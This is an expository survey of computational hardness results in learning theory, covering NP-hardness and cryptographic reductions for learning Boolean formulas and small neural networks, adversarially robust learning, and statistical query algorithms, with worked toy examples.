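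If the top operation is an AND, none of its branches can be a single variable x_i, because the formula would then reject the positive example for i. Every branch is therefore an OR, and the formula has the shape (L1 OR R1)(L2 OR R2)…(Lm OR Rm). We can replace this with L1L2…Lm OR R1R2…Rm. The new formula is true only when every bracket of the old one is true, so it still rejects all the negative examples. It also has an OR at the top, so the colouring argument of the previous paragraph applies. For instance, with the constraints {1,2} and {3,4}, the formula (x1 OR x2)(x3 OR x4) fits all the examples. Its replacement is x1x3 OR x2x4, which gives 1 and 3 one colour and 2 and 4 the other.

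For k-term DNF, a change of representation made the whole class learnable. Nobody has found such a change for read-once formulas, and Kearns and colleagues explain that finding one would be a major result, because a learner for read-once DNF alone would give a learner for all DNF formulas. Any DNF formula can be made read-once by adding copies of its repeated variables. For example, x1x2 OR x1x3 uses x1 twice, but if x1′ always has the same value as x1, then x1x2 OR x1′x3 expresses the same rule and is read-once. A distribution-free learner must work even when the copies always agree, and the argument holds for any form of hypothesis. Servedio cites a theorem by Lee that gives a slower method, which learns formulas with s occurrences of variables in time n^O(√s). For read-once formulas, this is at most n^O(√n).

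### At least k of these features

The rule "at most one 0" from the previous section is the same as "at least n − 1 of the n features are present". Pitt and Valiant call such a rule a *Boolean threshold function*. For a set Y of features and a number k, it accepts the objects that have at least k of the features in Y. Because the "at most one 0" rule fits the colouring examples of every instance, Pitt and Valiant cannot use those examples to show that threshold functions are hard to learn. For Theorem 5.1, they instead reduce from zero-one integer programming, another NP-complete problem.

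An instance has n unknowns z1, …, zn, each of which must be 0 or 1. Several upper limits each require the sum of some of the unknowns to be at most a number b, and a single lower limit requires the sum of some of them to be at least B. The learning problem has 2n features, in two halves of n bits:

- one positive example has only 0s in the first half and only 1s in the second;
- n negative examples are copies of it, each with one of the 1s changed to 0;
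- one positive example has 1s in the first half at the unknowns of the lower limit, and n − B 1s at the start of the second half;
- each upper limit gives a negative example with 1s in the first half at its unknowns, and n − b − 1 1s at the start of the second half.

Suppose that the rule "at least k of the features in Y" fits all these examples. The first positive example has at least k features in Y, but removing any one of its n features makes it negative. All n must therefore belong to Y, and k must equal n. Let z_i be 1 if Y contains feature i of the first half, and 0 otherwise. The other positive example has n − B features of Y in its second half, so it must have at least B in its first half, which is the lower limit. The negative example for an upper limit has n − b − 1 features of Y in its second half and must have fewer than n in total, so it has at most b in its first half. The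 values z_i therefore solve the integer programme. Conversely, any solution gives a fitting rule with k = n.

Take the limits z1 + z2 ≤ 1, z2 + z3 ≤ 1 and z1 + z2 + z3 ≥ 2. The solution is z1 = z3 = 1 and z2 = 0, and the corresponding rule is "at least 3 of the features 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6":

| Example | Comes from | Label | Features in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 111 | fixing k and the second half | positive | 3 |
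| 000 011, 000 101, 000 110 | fixing k and the second half | negative | 2 each |
| 111 100 | z1 + z2 + z3 ≥ 2 | positive | 3 |
| 110 100 | z1 + z2 ≤ 1 | negative | 2 |
| 011 100 | z2 + z3 ≤ 1 | negative | 2 |

The further limit z1 + z3 ≤ 1 adds the negative example 101 100. No two unknowns can now both be 1, so the integer programme has no solution and no Boolean threshold function fits the eight examples. However, they do fit a weighted rule that gives the six features the weights 2, 2, 2, 1, 3 and 3 and accepts a total of 7 or more. Both positive examples total exactly 7, and the negative ones total between 4 and 6.

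A rule with arbitrary real weights is a linear separator, or halfspace. Each labelled example gives a linear inequality in the unknown weights and threshold, and linear programming can find values that satisfy all the inequalities in polynomial time. If the weights must be 0 or 1, the same search is an integer programme. The reduction fails for real weights because a separator may exist even when the integer programme has no solution, so finding a separator does not answer the NP-complete question.

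There are infinitely many linear separators, so the bound with ln|H| does not apply. Servedio explains that the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension can roughly replace the logarithm. This dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. For linear separators it is n + 1, so a polynomial number of examples is again enough. Every Boolean threshold function is a linear separator, so the same method learns threshold functions improperly, though the user gets a list of weights instead of a checklist.

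A polynomial-time algorithm by Blum and others still learns linear separators when each label is flipped at random with a constant probability below 1/2. But if the errors can fall anywhere, then unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a separator that is right on a fraction 1/2 + ε of the data, even when one exists that is right on a fraction 1 − ε. According to Servedio, this holds for every constant ε > 0.

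### A network of three threshold nodes

Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, used the two-colour problem to study a three-node neural network. Two hidden nodes each compute a linear threshold function of n binary inputs, and an output node computes a linear threshold function of their two results. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some choice of weights and thresholds makes this network label a given set of examples correctly.

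Their main examples are Pitt and Valiant's with the 0s and 1s swapped and the labels swapped, plus the all-zero string as a positive example. Each element gives a negative example with a single 1, and each constraint gives a positive example with 1s at its elements. Each hidden node corresponds to a plane that divides the inputs. If the output node computes an AND, the positive examples must lie on the accepting side of both planes, and at least one plane must cut off each element's negative example. That plane determines the element's colour. No plane can cut off the negative examples of all the elements in a constraint, because each element would then have a negative weight low enough to cause a rejection by itself. These weights add up in the constraint's positive example, so the plane would reject that too.

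The output node could also compute an OR instead of an AND. If one hidden node accepted strings with no 1s and the other accepted strings with at least two, an OR of the two would fit the main examples of every instance, colourable or not. Blum and Rivest rule this out by adding three inputs, u, v and w, and six examples in which all the original inputs are 0. The examples with uvw set to 101 and 011 are positive, and those with 100, 010, 001 and 111 are negative. The network can fit these six examples only if the positive examples all lie in one of the regions that the two planes create.

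The theorem is about fitting the data with one fixed network. Blum and Rivest note that another network, or another encoding of the input, may make the same task easy. This is true of their own hard examples. If s is the number of 1s among the original inputs, the rule "accept if (s − 1)² − u − v − w + 2uw + 2vw − 2uv > 1/2" fits all the examples of every instance. Linear programming can find such a rule once the products of pairs of inputs are added as inputs.

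Blum and Rivest left open whether their theorem extends to nodes with smooth outputs, such as sigmoids. Proofs for three-node networks with particular continuous functions followed in the 1990s. Abrahamsen's *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* considers the more general problem of deciding whether a given network has weights that keep its total error below a given bound. This problem is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. Most researchers expect ER, the class of such problems, to be strictly larger than NP. If it is, the training problem is not in NP.

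### Rules that cover only some of the positives

Pitt and Valiant also consider learners that look for a useful rule of thumb instead of a complete rule. The learner must find a rule that accepts at least a fraction c of the positive examples and less than a fraction ε of the negative ones, whenever such a rule exists in the prescribed form. Theorem 6.1 shows that when the target is a DNF formula and the rule must be a single conjunction, no polynomial-time learner can do this for any fixed rational c strictly between 0 and 1, unless RP = NP.

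The reduction starts from a graph and again makes a positive example from each vertex and a negative example from each edge. A conjunction with a negated variable accepts at most one positive example, so only plain variables matter. A conjunction of plain variables accepts the positive example for vertex i exactly when it omits x_i. If it omits both x_i and x_j, it also accepts the string with 0s at i and j, so i and j cannot share an edge. The vertices whose positive examples it accepts therefore form an *independent set*, in which no two vertices share an edge. Deciding whether a graph has an independent set containing a fraction c of its vertices is NP-complete.

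In the four-element instance of the previous section, whose graph is the path 1–2–3–4, the conjunction x2x4 covers the positive examples for 1 and 3. No conjunction that avoids the negatives covers three of the four positives, because any three vertices of the path include two neighbours. Valiant proved an earlier version in 1985 for rules that must produce no false positives. Pitt and Valiant removed that condition and noted that hardness also holds for answers with any fixed number of terms.

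Theorem 6.2 again rules out false positives, and its conclusion is much stronger. The target is a read-once formula over N variables, so some read-once formula classifies every example correctly. Unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time learner can always find a read-once formula that accepts at least a fraction exp(−N^(1/3)) of the positive examples and none of the negative ones. For N = 1,000, that fraction is e^(−10), or about one positive example in 22,000.

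To prove this, Pitt and Valiant repeat the colouring problem many times within each example. An instance with n elements becomes a learning problem with N = n³ variables, arranged in n² blocks of n. A positive example has exactly one 0 in each block, in a random position. A negative example has at least one block whose 0s are exactly the elements of some constraint. If a colouring exists, joining the two-term formulas for all the blocks with AND gives a read-once formula that fits every example.

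Suppose that a read-once formula accepts no negative examples. Call a block *covered* if, for every position in it, the formula accepts some positive example with the 0 in that position. We can get a colouring from a covered block by essentially the two-case argument above. If no block is covered, each block has a position where no accepted positive example has its 0. The formula then accepts at most a fraction (1 − 1/n)^(n²) of the positives, which is less than e^(−n) = exp(−N^(1/3)). So if the formula accepts at least a fraction exp(−N^(1/3)) of the positives, it must have a covered block.

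The proof of Theorem 6.2 needs a separate condition forbidding false positives. The proof of Theorem 6.1 uses one negative example per edge, so a small enough ε rules out any mistake on them. Theorem 6.2 involves exponentially many negative examples, so a formula could accept some of them and still keep its error below any polynomially small ε.

The requirement that the answer be read-once also matters. The two-term formula for each block is equivalent to a 2-CNF formula, so the whole target is too. Valiant's elimination algorithm can therefore learn it as a 2-CNF formula without ever accepting a negative example.

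### The open questions of 1988

The proofs do not rule out learning under natural families of distributions, but Pitt and Valiant thought it hard to justify assuming uniform or normal distributions in applications. They ended the paper by asking whether DNF and CNF formulas can be learned from examples and how learnability relates to approximating NP-hard problems. They also asked whether reasonable restrictions on the distribution would make some of the hard classes learnable, and what information besides examples would make them learnable.

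Later work on approximation strengthened the hardness results for proper learning, as the colouring theorems in the previous section did for k-term DNF.

Restricting the distribution helps. Kearns and colleagues report a polynomial-time algorithm for read-once DNF when the positive and negative examples are uniformly distributed. For general DNF with polynomially many terms, Servedio cites an algorithm by Verbeurgt that takes time n^O(log(n/ε)) under the uniform distribution. A term with t literals accepts a uniformly random string with probability 2^(−t), so the learner can ignore long terms. This argument fails for an arbitrary distribution, which may favour strings that satisfy a very long term. No known polynomial-time algorithm learns DNF from random examples alone, even under the uniform distribution. Polynomial-size DNF formulas can express any rule that depends on only log n of the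 variables, and finding those variables is already a hard search problem.

The most useful other source of information has been the *membership query*, which lets the learner choose a string and ask for its label. Take the monotone target x2x4 OR x1x3 and the accepted string 1111. The learner changes each 1 to 0 in turn, and restores it if the target no longer accepts the string. The first and third bits stay 0, while the second and fourth are restored. This leaves 0101, whose 1s mark the variables in the term x2x4. Angluin turned this idea into a polynomial-time algorithm for monotone DNF under every distribution. The colouring reduction does not apply to a learner that makes membership queries, because the reduction can label only the strings it has constructed. To label another string, such as 0101, it would need to know the target, and hence a colouring. Servedio also cites efficient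 query algorithms for several classes of read-once formulas, and one by Jackson for general DNF under the uniform distribution.

Queries have not yet been enough to learn general DNF under an arbitrary distribution. *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* gives an algorithm for formulas whose terms all have the same number of literals. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows like a power of a logarithm. The algorithm takes a random walk from a positive example by flipping random bits, using queries to stay among the strings the formula accepts. While the walk stays among strings that satisfy one term, that term's variables keep their values and the others become random, which reveals the term. For unrestricted DNF, the same technique produces only a list of candidates that, with high probability, includes at least one term of the target.

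It is still unknown whether DNF can be learned from random examples alone under every distribution, which is the first question on Pitt and Valiant's list. The fastest known algorithm writes the target as a polynomial threshold of degree about n^(1/3). Minsky and Papert had already described a DNF formula with n^(1/3) terms that cannot be written this way with a substantially lower degree, so a much faster learner will probably need a different method.

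## Cryptographic hardness that holds for every form of hypothesis

Unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time learner can reliably fit Pitt and Valiant's colouring examples with a k-term formula, yet a k-CNF formula fits them all. Such theorems therefore leave open whether an efficient program of any form could predict the labels. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), Kearns and Valiant argue that, for practical purposes, the learnability of a class remains unresolved until someone either finds a polynomial-time learner or proves that none exists for any form of hypothesis. They call such a proof representation-independent.

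Learning can even be defined without a hypothesis. In *Towards Representation Independence in PAC Learning*, Warmuth describes a *prediction algorithm*, which receives polynomially many labelled examples and one unlabelled input, and outputs only a guess at the missing label. The guess may be wrong with probability at most ε. A class is predictable in polynomial time exactly when it is learnable by some class of hypotheses that can be evaluated in polynomial time. Both k-term DNF (for fixed k) and Boolean threshold functions are predictable in this sense. Proving that a class is hard to predict requires functions whose values no efficient program can guess, which cryptography provides.

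### Functions that look random

A *one-way function* f is easy to compute but hard to invert. If we choose x at random and reveal only f(x), no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to the same value. ("Negligible" means smaller than one over any polynomial.) Multiplying two large random primes is a standard candidate, since nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that factors the product on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would imply P ≠ NP.

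A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell from a truly random one, except with negligible advantage. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed how to build one from any one-way function. A *pseudorandom function family* extends the idea to functions. It contains one function f_s for each n-bit seed s, and anyone who knows s can compute f_s quickly. But a polynomial-time algorithm that does not know s cannot tell a random member of the family from a function whose values are set by independent coin tosses, even if it can query the function at any inputs it chooses.

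Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali built such families from a generator that doubles the length of its seed. The computation of f_s(x) starts with the string s and goes through the bits of x in order. At each bit, it applies the generator to the current string and keeps the left half of the result if the bit is 0, or the right half if it is 1. The first bit of the final string is f_s(x). An input of 100 bits takes 100 applications of the generator, although the tree of possible choices has 2^100 leaves.

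Servedio recounts that Valiant noticed in 1984 that these families must be hard to learn. Suppose a learner for such a family existed, and a box contained either a random f_s or a truly random function. The learner could be run with ε = δ = 0.1 on random inputs labelled by querying the box, and its hypothesis h could then be tested on 100 new inputs. If the box contains some f_s, then with probability at least 0.9 h is at least 90 per cent accurate, and a hypothesis that accurate will almost always get more than 75 of the 100 right. If the function is truly random, its values at the new inputs are coin tosses independent of h, and the chance of more than 75 correct guesses is below one in a million. The test would therefore distinguish the two cases, which contradicts the definition of the family.

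The test uses only the predictions of h, so the argument holds for any form of h, unlike the 1988 reductions. It also works under the uniform distribution and covers learners that make membership queries, since the box can answer those too. The hardness does not come from a shortage of examples. With 100-bit seeds the family has 2^100 members, and by the logarithmic bound 1,447 examples are enough at ε = δ = 0.05.

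The argument requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP means that every fast algorithm fails on some instances, whereas a one-way function exists only if fast algorithms fail on nearly all random instances. By itself, the argument shows only that the broad class of all polynomial-size circuits is hard to learn.

### The eavesdropper as a learner

Kearns and Valiant looked for much simpler classes that are hard to learn, starting from public-key cryptography. Alice publishes a program for a *trapdoor function* f, a one-way function that becomes easy to invert with a certain secret, which she keeps. Bob encrypts a message x by computing f(x), and Eve, who listens in, sees only f(x). But Eve can also run Alice's program on messages she makes up, which gives her as many pairs of ciphertext and message as she likes. Each pair is a labelled example of the decryption function. If she could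 learn that function from examples, she could read Bob's messages. So if the system is secure, no efficient program can learn its decryption function, even though Alice's secret gives the function a short description.

In the RSA system, Alice publishes the product N of two secret primes and an exponent e. The ciphertext of x is x^e mod N, the remainder when x^e is divided by N. Alice also knows a decrypting exponent d, and raising the ciphertext to the power d modulo N gives back x. With the toy primes 5 and 11, N is 55, and the exponent e = 3 has the decrypting exponent d = 27. The message 7 is encrypted as 13, because 7³ = 343 = 6 × 55 + 13, and decrypting 13 gives 13^27 mod 55 = 7.

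*The Computational Complexity of Machine Learning*, by Kearns, gives the reduction in full. Each example is a ciphertext, labeled with the last bit of its message. Given only N and e, Eve runs the supposed learner. To supply a positive example, she encrypts a random x that ends in 1 and gives the learner the ciphertext. For a negative example, she uses an x that ends in 0. The resulting hypothesis guesses the last bit of messages that Eve has not seen. By a theorem of Alexi and others, any efficient method that guesses this bit correctly with probability at least 1/2 + 1/p, for some polynomial p in the length of N, can be turned into an efficient method for recovering whole messages. Even *weak* learning, which requires accuracy only slightly above one half, would therefore break RSA.

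As it stands, the target is a complicated function, because raising a number to the power d takes a long chain of squarings, each of which needs the result of the one before. Kearns and Valiant avoid this by putting the squarings into the example. Instead of the ciphertext y alone, the learner receives y, y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on, all modulo N. Eve can compute these herself, so they give her no new information. In the toy case, the example for the message 7 lists 13, 4, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16, followed by N and e. Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, the target multiplies the first, second, fourth and fifth numbers, gets 7 modulo 55, and outputs its last bit, 1. Only the choice of which numbers to multiply remains secret. Beame, Cook and Hoover had shown that circuits of logarithmic depth can carry out such multiplications, and any circuit of that depth can be rewritten as a Boolean formula of polynomial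 size. The examples are long, at about 4.2 million bits each when the primes have 1,024 bits.

So if RSA is secure, no efficient program of any form learns polynomial-size Boolean formulas, even weakly. Kearns and Valiant prove the same from two other assumptions, either of which would suffice:

- Factoring *Blum integers* is hard. These are products of two primes that both leave the remainder 3 when divided by 4. Encryption here is essentially squaring modulo N, and Rabin had proved that undoing it is as hard as factoring N.
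- Recognising *quadratic residues*, the numbers that are squares modulo N, is hard. Positive examples are easy to make by squaring. To make negative ones, the reduction multiplies squares by a fixed non-square u. It has no direct way to check that u is a non-square, but a random candidate of the right kind is one half the time, so the reduction repeats the whole run with new candidates until a hypothesis passes a test of its accuracy.

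The conclusion extends to circuits of threshold gates with a constant number of layers and to deterministic finite automata, machines that read a string once from left to right and store only which of a finite number of states they are in. Pitt and Warmuth had shown that a learner for these automata would yield a learner for formulas.

Kearns adds that even monotone read-once formulas are hard to learn. The proof copies variables, as in the argument that linked read-once DNF to general DNF, and gives each negated occurrence an input that always has the opposite value. Pitt and Valiant's theorem on read-once formulas had left open whether a change of representation could make these formulas efficiently learnable, and this result shows that none can if any one of the three number-theoretic problems is hard.

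*When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, by Angluin and Michael Kharitonov, extends the hardness argument to learners that make membership queries. A query amounts to asking Alice to decrypt a ciphertext of Eve's choosing, so the proof needs a cryptosystem that stays secure when Eve can make such requests. Naor and Yung had already constructed one. Servedio reports a different kind of result for DNF formulas. Under a plausible assumption about one-way functions, either polynomial-size DNF formulas can be learned from random examples alone under every distribution, or they cannot be learned even with membership queries.

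### Why NP-hardness has not been enough

All these theorems assume more than P ≠ NP. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao, in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions* (2008), asked whether P ≠ NP alone could imply that polynomial-size circuits are hard to learn when the learner may output any efficient hypothesis. They left the question open but showed that the usual kinds of proof are unlikely to answer it.

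Their first result concerns the type of reduction behind, to their knowledge, every earlier NP-hardness theorem about learning. It turns an instance of an NP-hard problem into examples that some allowed rule fits if and only if the answer to the instance is yes. If such a reduction existed with any small circuit allowed as the rule, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy is a sequence of ever larger complexity classes that begins with P and NP, and most complexity theorists believe that no two levels are equal.

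The second result covers reductions that call the learner repeatedly and do any efficient computation with the hypotheses it returns, as long as the calls fall into a constant number of rounds. One could use such a reduction to build a one-way function from any NP problem that is hard on average. Nobody knows how to do that, and Applebaum and colleagues consider it a potential breakthrough in cryptography. Both results also hold for *agnostic* learning, where the labels need not fit any rule in the class and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class.

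The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the reduction calls the learner once. The reduction's source of examples is an efficient program that tosses some coins r and computes from them an input x and a label y. Suppose that one-way functions do not exist. Then, given x, we can usually find coins r′ that lead the program to the same x, and read off the label it computes from r′. If the labels depend only on the inputs, this label is correct. We have then predicted the labels without learning the rule. Our predictor works only for this one source, so it is no substitute for a general learner, but the reduction needs nothing more than accurate predictions on this source. The reduction and the predictor together solve the NP-complete problem. (The inverter comes with a guarantee only for random instances, which is why the theorem speaks of hardness on average.)

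In the 1988 construction, recovering the coins is trivial, since anyone who sees 0111 knows that it came from element 1 and is positive.

The theorems of Applebaum and colleagues do not rule out reductions in which the number of rounds grows with the size of the instance, or proofs that do not use reductions to a learner. They could not disprove that P ≠ NP implies hardness of learning, because this implication is true if one-way functions exist. They are also not evidence that learning is easy.

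The converse question is whether hardness of learning would be enough to build cryptography. This is doubtful in the distribution-free model, where hardness means only that each learner fails for some target and some distribution. The distribution may differ from one learner to the next, and there may be no efficient way to draw examples from it, in which case Alice cannot use it. Versions of the problem without these defects do yield cryptography. *On White-Box Learning and Public-Key Encryption* (Liu, Mazor and Pass, 2024) studies the *white-box* problem, in which the learner receives the code of the program that generates the examples and must still produce a small circuit that approximates the labels. The paper proves that the hardness of a version of this task is enough to construct public-key encryption.

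### Telling true labels from random ones

Kearns and Valiant's targets are formulas that multiply large numbers, which are very different from a DNF formula with a few terms. Another line of work studies targets much closer to such DNF formulas. It starts from the test used above for pseudorandom functions, in which a learner reveals whether labels follow a rule or are random. *On Learning vs. Refutation* proves that a class can be PAC learned efficiently exactly when we can efficiently recognise that a sample with random labels does not fit any rule in the class. We can therefore show that a class is hard to learn by finding samples whose labels look random but follow a rule in the class.

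Random constraint problems are a natural source of hardness assumptions. In a random k-SAT formula, each clause is an OR of k randomly chosen literals, and with enough clauses, almost certainly no assignment satisfies them all. *Refuting* such formulas means efficiently distinguishing them from satisfiable ones. Servedio describes how Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz in 2014 made a strong assumption that refuting random constraint problems is hard, and used it to prove that DNF is hard to learn with any form of hypothesis, even when the number of terms grows arbitrarily slowly with n. Within about a year, Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer disproved the assumption by finding an efficient refutation algorithm.

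The same method worked with better assumptions. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz assumed only that refuting random k-SAT is hard for large k, and showed that DNF formulas are hard to learn when the number of terms grows faster than log n. Daniely and Vardi (2021) recovered the full 2014 conclusion for DNF from an assumption about *local* pseudorandom generators, in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. Their result cannot be extended to a constant number of terms, because k-term DNF is learnable with k-CNF hypotheses for every constant k. If the assumption is right, it answers Pitt and Valiant's question: DNF cannot be learned from examples, whatever the form of the hypothesis.

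### Small neural networks

These theorems apply directly to neural networks, because a threshold gate is a simple artificial neuron. An AND of halfspaces, for example, is a network with one *hidden layer*, a layer of nodes between the inputs and the output. The negation of a DNF formula has this form, with one hidden node per term. The following hardness results hold for every efficient form of hypothesis:

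| Target network | Problem assumed to be hard | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A constant number of layers of threshold nodes | Inverting RSA, factoring Blum integers or recognising quadratic residues | Encoded ciphertexts |
| Five layers of majority nodes | Factoring Blum integers | Uniform, even with membership queries |
| One hidden layer of n^c threshold nodes, for any constant c > 0 | Approximating a shortest-vector problem on lattices | Some distribution on n-bit strings |
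| One hidden layer whose number of threshold nodes grows with n, however slowly | Breaking local pseudorandom generators | Some distribution |
| A single threshold node, with a small constant fraction of the labels wrong | Refuting random systems of parity equations | Some distribution |

The first row is due to Kearns and Valiant. Servedio attributes the others, in order, to Naor and Reingold, to Klivans and Sherstov, to Daniely and Vardi, and to Daniely alone. Daniely's result strengthens the NP-hardness result for finding a separator in badly labelled data, which applied only when the answer had to be a halfspace. It shows that no efficient program can reliably do noticeably better than guessing, whatever form its hypothesis takes.

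The results marked "some distribution" in the table have the same limitation as the 1988 theorems. The second row does not, and adding one layer to the networks extends it from uniform bits to Gaussian inputs. Each bit of a uniformly random labeled string is replaced by the absolute value of a random Gaussian number, with a plus sign for 1 and a minus sign for 0. This produces an ordinary Gaussian vector, which keeps the string's label. A first layer of threshold nodes recovers the bits from the signs, and the original five layers compute the label from the bits. A learner for six-layer threshold networks on Gaussian inputs would therefore also learn the five-layer networks on uniform bits.

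Modern networks mostly use ReLU nodes, which output max(0, t) instead of the 0 or 1 of a threshold node. The hardness of learning DNF formulas carries over to these networks. In the target x2x4 OR x1x3, let u be the number of 0s among x2 and x4, and v the number among x1 and x3. Then max(0, 1 − u) is 1 if the first term is true and 0 otherwise, and max(0, 1 − v) does the same for the second term. Their sum exceeds 1/2 exactly when the target is true. A k-term DNF formula can thus be written as a network with k hidden ReLU nodes, and under Daniely and Vardi's assumption such networks are hard to learn in the distribution-free model as soon as k grows with n.

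Learning remains hard even when the learner can train a network larger than the target. Kearns contrasts his results with the NP-completeness theorem of Blum and Rivest, which fixes the network to be trained. He assumes that some constant-depth threshold network fits the sample, but lets the learner use a network of any shape. Its size may be any fixed power of the smallest possible size, multiplied by |S|^β, where |S| is the number of bits in the sample and β is any constant below 1. Finding such a network is still as hard as the three number-theoretic problems. The constant β must be below 1 because a network as large as the sample could memorise it.

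Blum and Rivest's network, when its output node computes an AND, is an intersection of two halfspaces. Alekhnovich and colleagues showed that this class is NP-hard to learn even if the learner may output an intersection of any constant number of halfspaces. The cryptographic theorems do not cover this class because they require the number of hidden nodes to grow. In 2008, Applebaum and colleagues listed it among the classes for which nobody knew of an efficient learner of any kind.

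## The 2018 Gaussian task: easy to learn, hard to learn robustly

The cryptographic theorems concern rules that no efficient program can learn at all. Adversarial examples are a different problem, because they fool classifiers that are accurate on ordinary inputs. If computational limits cause this problem, there should be tasks that are easy to learn but hard to learn robustly. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) constructed one in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*.

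In their setting, an input is a vector of d real numbers. Inputs of class 0 come from a distribution D0 and inputs of class 1 from a distribution D1. The family of possible pairs (D0, D1) is known, but the actual pair is not. The learner receives n examples of each class. A classifier has *robust error* at most δ at radius ρ if its constant-in-the-ball risk is at most δ for each class. This means that, for an input drawn from either class, the probability that the classifier gives a label other than the input's own anywhere within distance ρ is at most δ. (Here δ bounds an error, not the learner's probability of failure.) The paper's theorems use this constant-in-the-ball risk, and the main result depends on that choice, although the introduction describes the exact-in-the-ball risk.

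### Four explanations

Every classification algorithm known in 2018 was vulnerable to adversarial examples. Bubeck and colleagues list four mutually exclusive reasons why this might be so:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
3. The data are sufficient, but finding the classifier takes too much computation.
4. An efficient algorithm exists, and nobody has found it yet.

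Fawzi and colleagues had argued for the first explanation, that no robust classifier exists. They suppose that an image is g(r), where r is a vector of d Gaussian noise values, typically of length about √d, and g turns noise into pixels. When d is large, nearly all noise vectors lie within a constant distance of any set that has a fair share of the probability. So for any classifier, a change of constant length in r can alter the decision on most images. If g stretches distances by at most a factor L, the image changes by at most about L. Bubeck and colleagues answer that people classify images quite reliably despite small changes, so robust classifiers seem to exist. They suspect that L is too large for real images for the bound to matter.

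Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, and found adversarial examples near most points. But a classifier that uses only the vector's length solves this task robustly and is easy to find, so the failure comes from those particular networks.

Schmidt and colleagues supported the second explanation, that robust learning needs too much data, with a task in d dimensions where ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs about √d. The large literature on defences can be read as a test of the fourth, that the right algorithm has not yet been found. According to Bubeck and colleagues, nobody had yet linked adversarial examples to the third, that the data are sufficient but finding a robust classifier takes too much computation. They offer evidence against the second explanation and prove, within a restricted model of computation, that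 the third is possible.

### How many examples a robust classifier needs

Suppose that a finite family F contains, for every pair of distributions in the task, a classifier with robust error at most δ. Bubeck and colleagues prove that a learner can then find a classifier with robust error at most δ + δ′, with probability at least 2/3, from about

((δ + δ′)/δ′²) · log|F|

examples of each class, times a constant. The learner goes through F and chooses the classifier with the smallest robust error on the sample. Each classifier's score is its robust error on the class where it does worse.

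The proof compares every score with the midpoint δ + δ′/2. F contains a classifier f* whose true robust error is at most δ, so its score is unlikely to exceed the midpoint. Call a classifier bad if its true robust error on some class is above δ + δ′. Its errors on n examples of that class behave like heads in n tosses of a biased coin. By the Chernoff bound, a standard estimate for such counts, the fraction of errors is at or below the midpoint with probability at most exp(−nδ′²/(8(δ + δ′))). There are at most |F| bad classifiers, so the probability that any of them scores at or below the midpoint is at most |F| times this bound. That product becomes small once n exceeds (8(δ + δ′)/δ′²)(ln|F| + c) for a suitable constant c. Then f* probably has a lower score than every bad classifier, in which case the learner's choice has robust error at most δ + δ′.

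For |F| = 2^1000, δ = 0 and δ′ = 0.1, the first factor is 10 and ln|F| is about 693, which gives about 7,000 examples times the unspecified constant. The constant can be 1 when δ = 0, because a bad classifier then survives n examples with probability below 0.9^n, as in the calculation for ordinary learning. With 6,943 examples of each class, the chance that any bad classifier among the 2^1000 survives is below 1/3.

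The radius does not appear in the bound. The proof is the usual argument for finite classes, applied to robust errors instead of ordinary ones. The same difficulty remains, because the learner still has to search through F.

Real data do not come with a finite family, so Bubeck and colleagues extend the theorem to data that neural networks can generate from Gaussian noise. If the generating networks have w weights, each between −B and B, in ℓ layers of at most d nodes, then wℓ log(dB/δ′) replaces log|F|, up to a constant and a small loss of radius. This is polynomial but can be large. For example, a million weights in ten layers, with d = 1,000, B = 1, δ = 0 and δ′ = 0.1, give about 900 million examples, again times a constant. The bound therefore shows that the amount of data needed is not exponential, but it doesn't show that any existing image dataset is big enough.

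Later work has strengthened the case against the second explanation. For infinite classes, the learner that minimises robust error on the sample can fail. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro found a class of Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly under a certain choice of allowed perturbations. But Hanneke and Shaeiri, in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026), prove that with an improper learner, distribution-free robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, for every class of finite dimension and every choice of allowed perturbations. Their learner keeps each example with probability 1/2, picks a classifier with the least robust error on what remains, and takes a majority vote of the classifiers from all possible subsamples. Montasser independently obtained the same bound for the case in which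 some rule in the class makes no robust errors, in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026). These are worst-case comparisons, so robustness may still require extra data under a particular distribution. They also assume that the learner can minimise robust error, which may be the computationally hard step.

### Statistical queries

To show that the third explanation is possible, Bubeck and colleagues restrict the learner instead of assuming that some problem is hard. A *statistical query* algorithm never sees individual examples. It submits a function h with values between 0 and 1, and an oracle returns the average of h over each class, accurate to within a tolerance τ. The errors need not be random, and when proving a lower bound, one may assume the least helpful answers that τ allows. For labelled strings of bits, *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem,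 and the Statistical Query Model* gives the example of querying the probability that the first two bits are equal and the label is positive.

Kearns introduced the model to design learners that tolerate random errors in the labels, since one can estimate the correct averages from noisy data. The model covers much of machine learning. For example, gradient descent needs only the direction in which to change the weights at each step, averaged over the data. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique* (2012) reports that researchers had found statistical query versions of all known learning techniques except Gaussian elimination.

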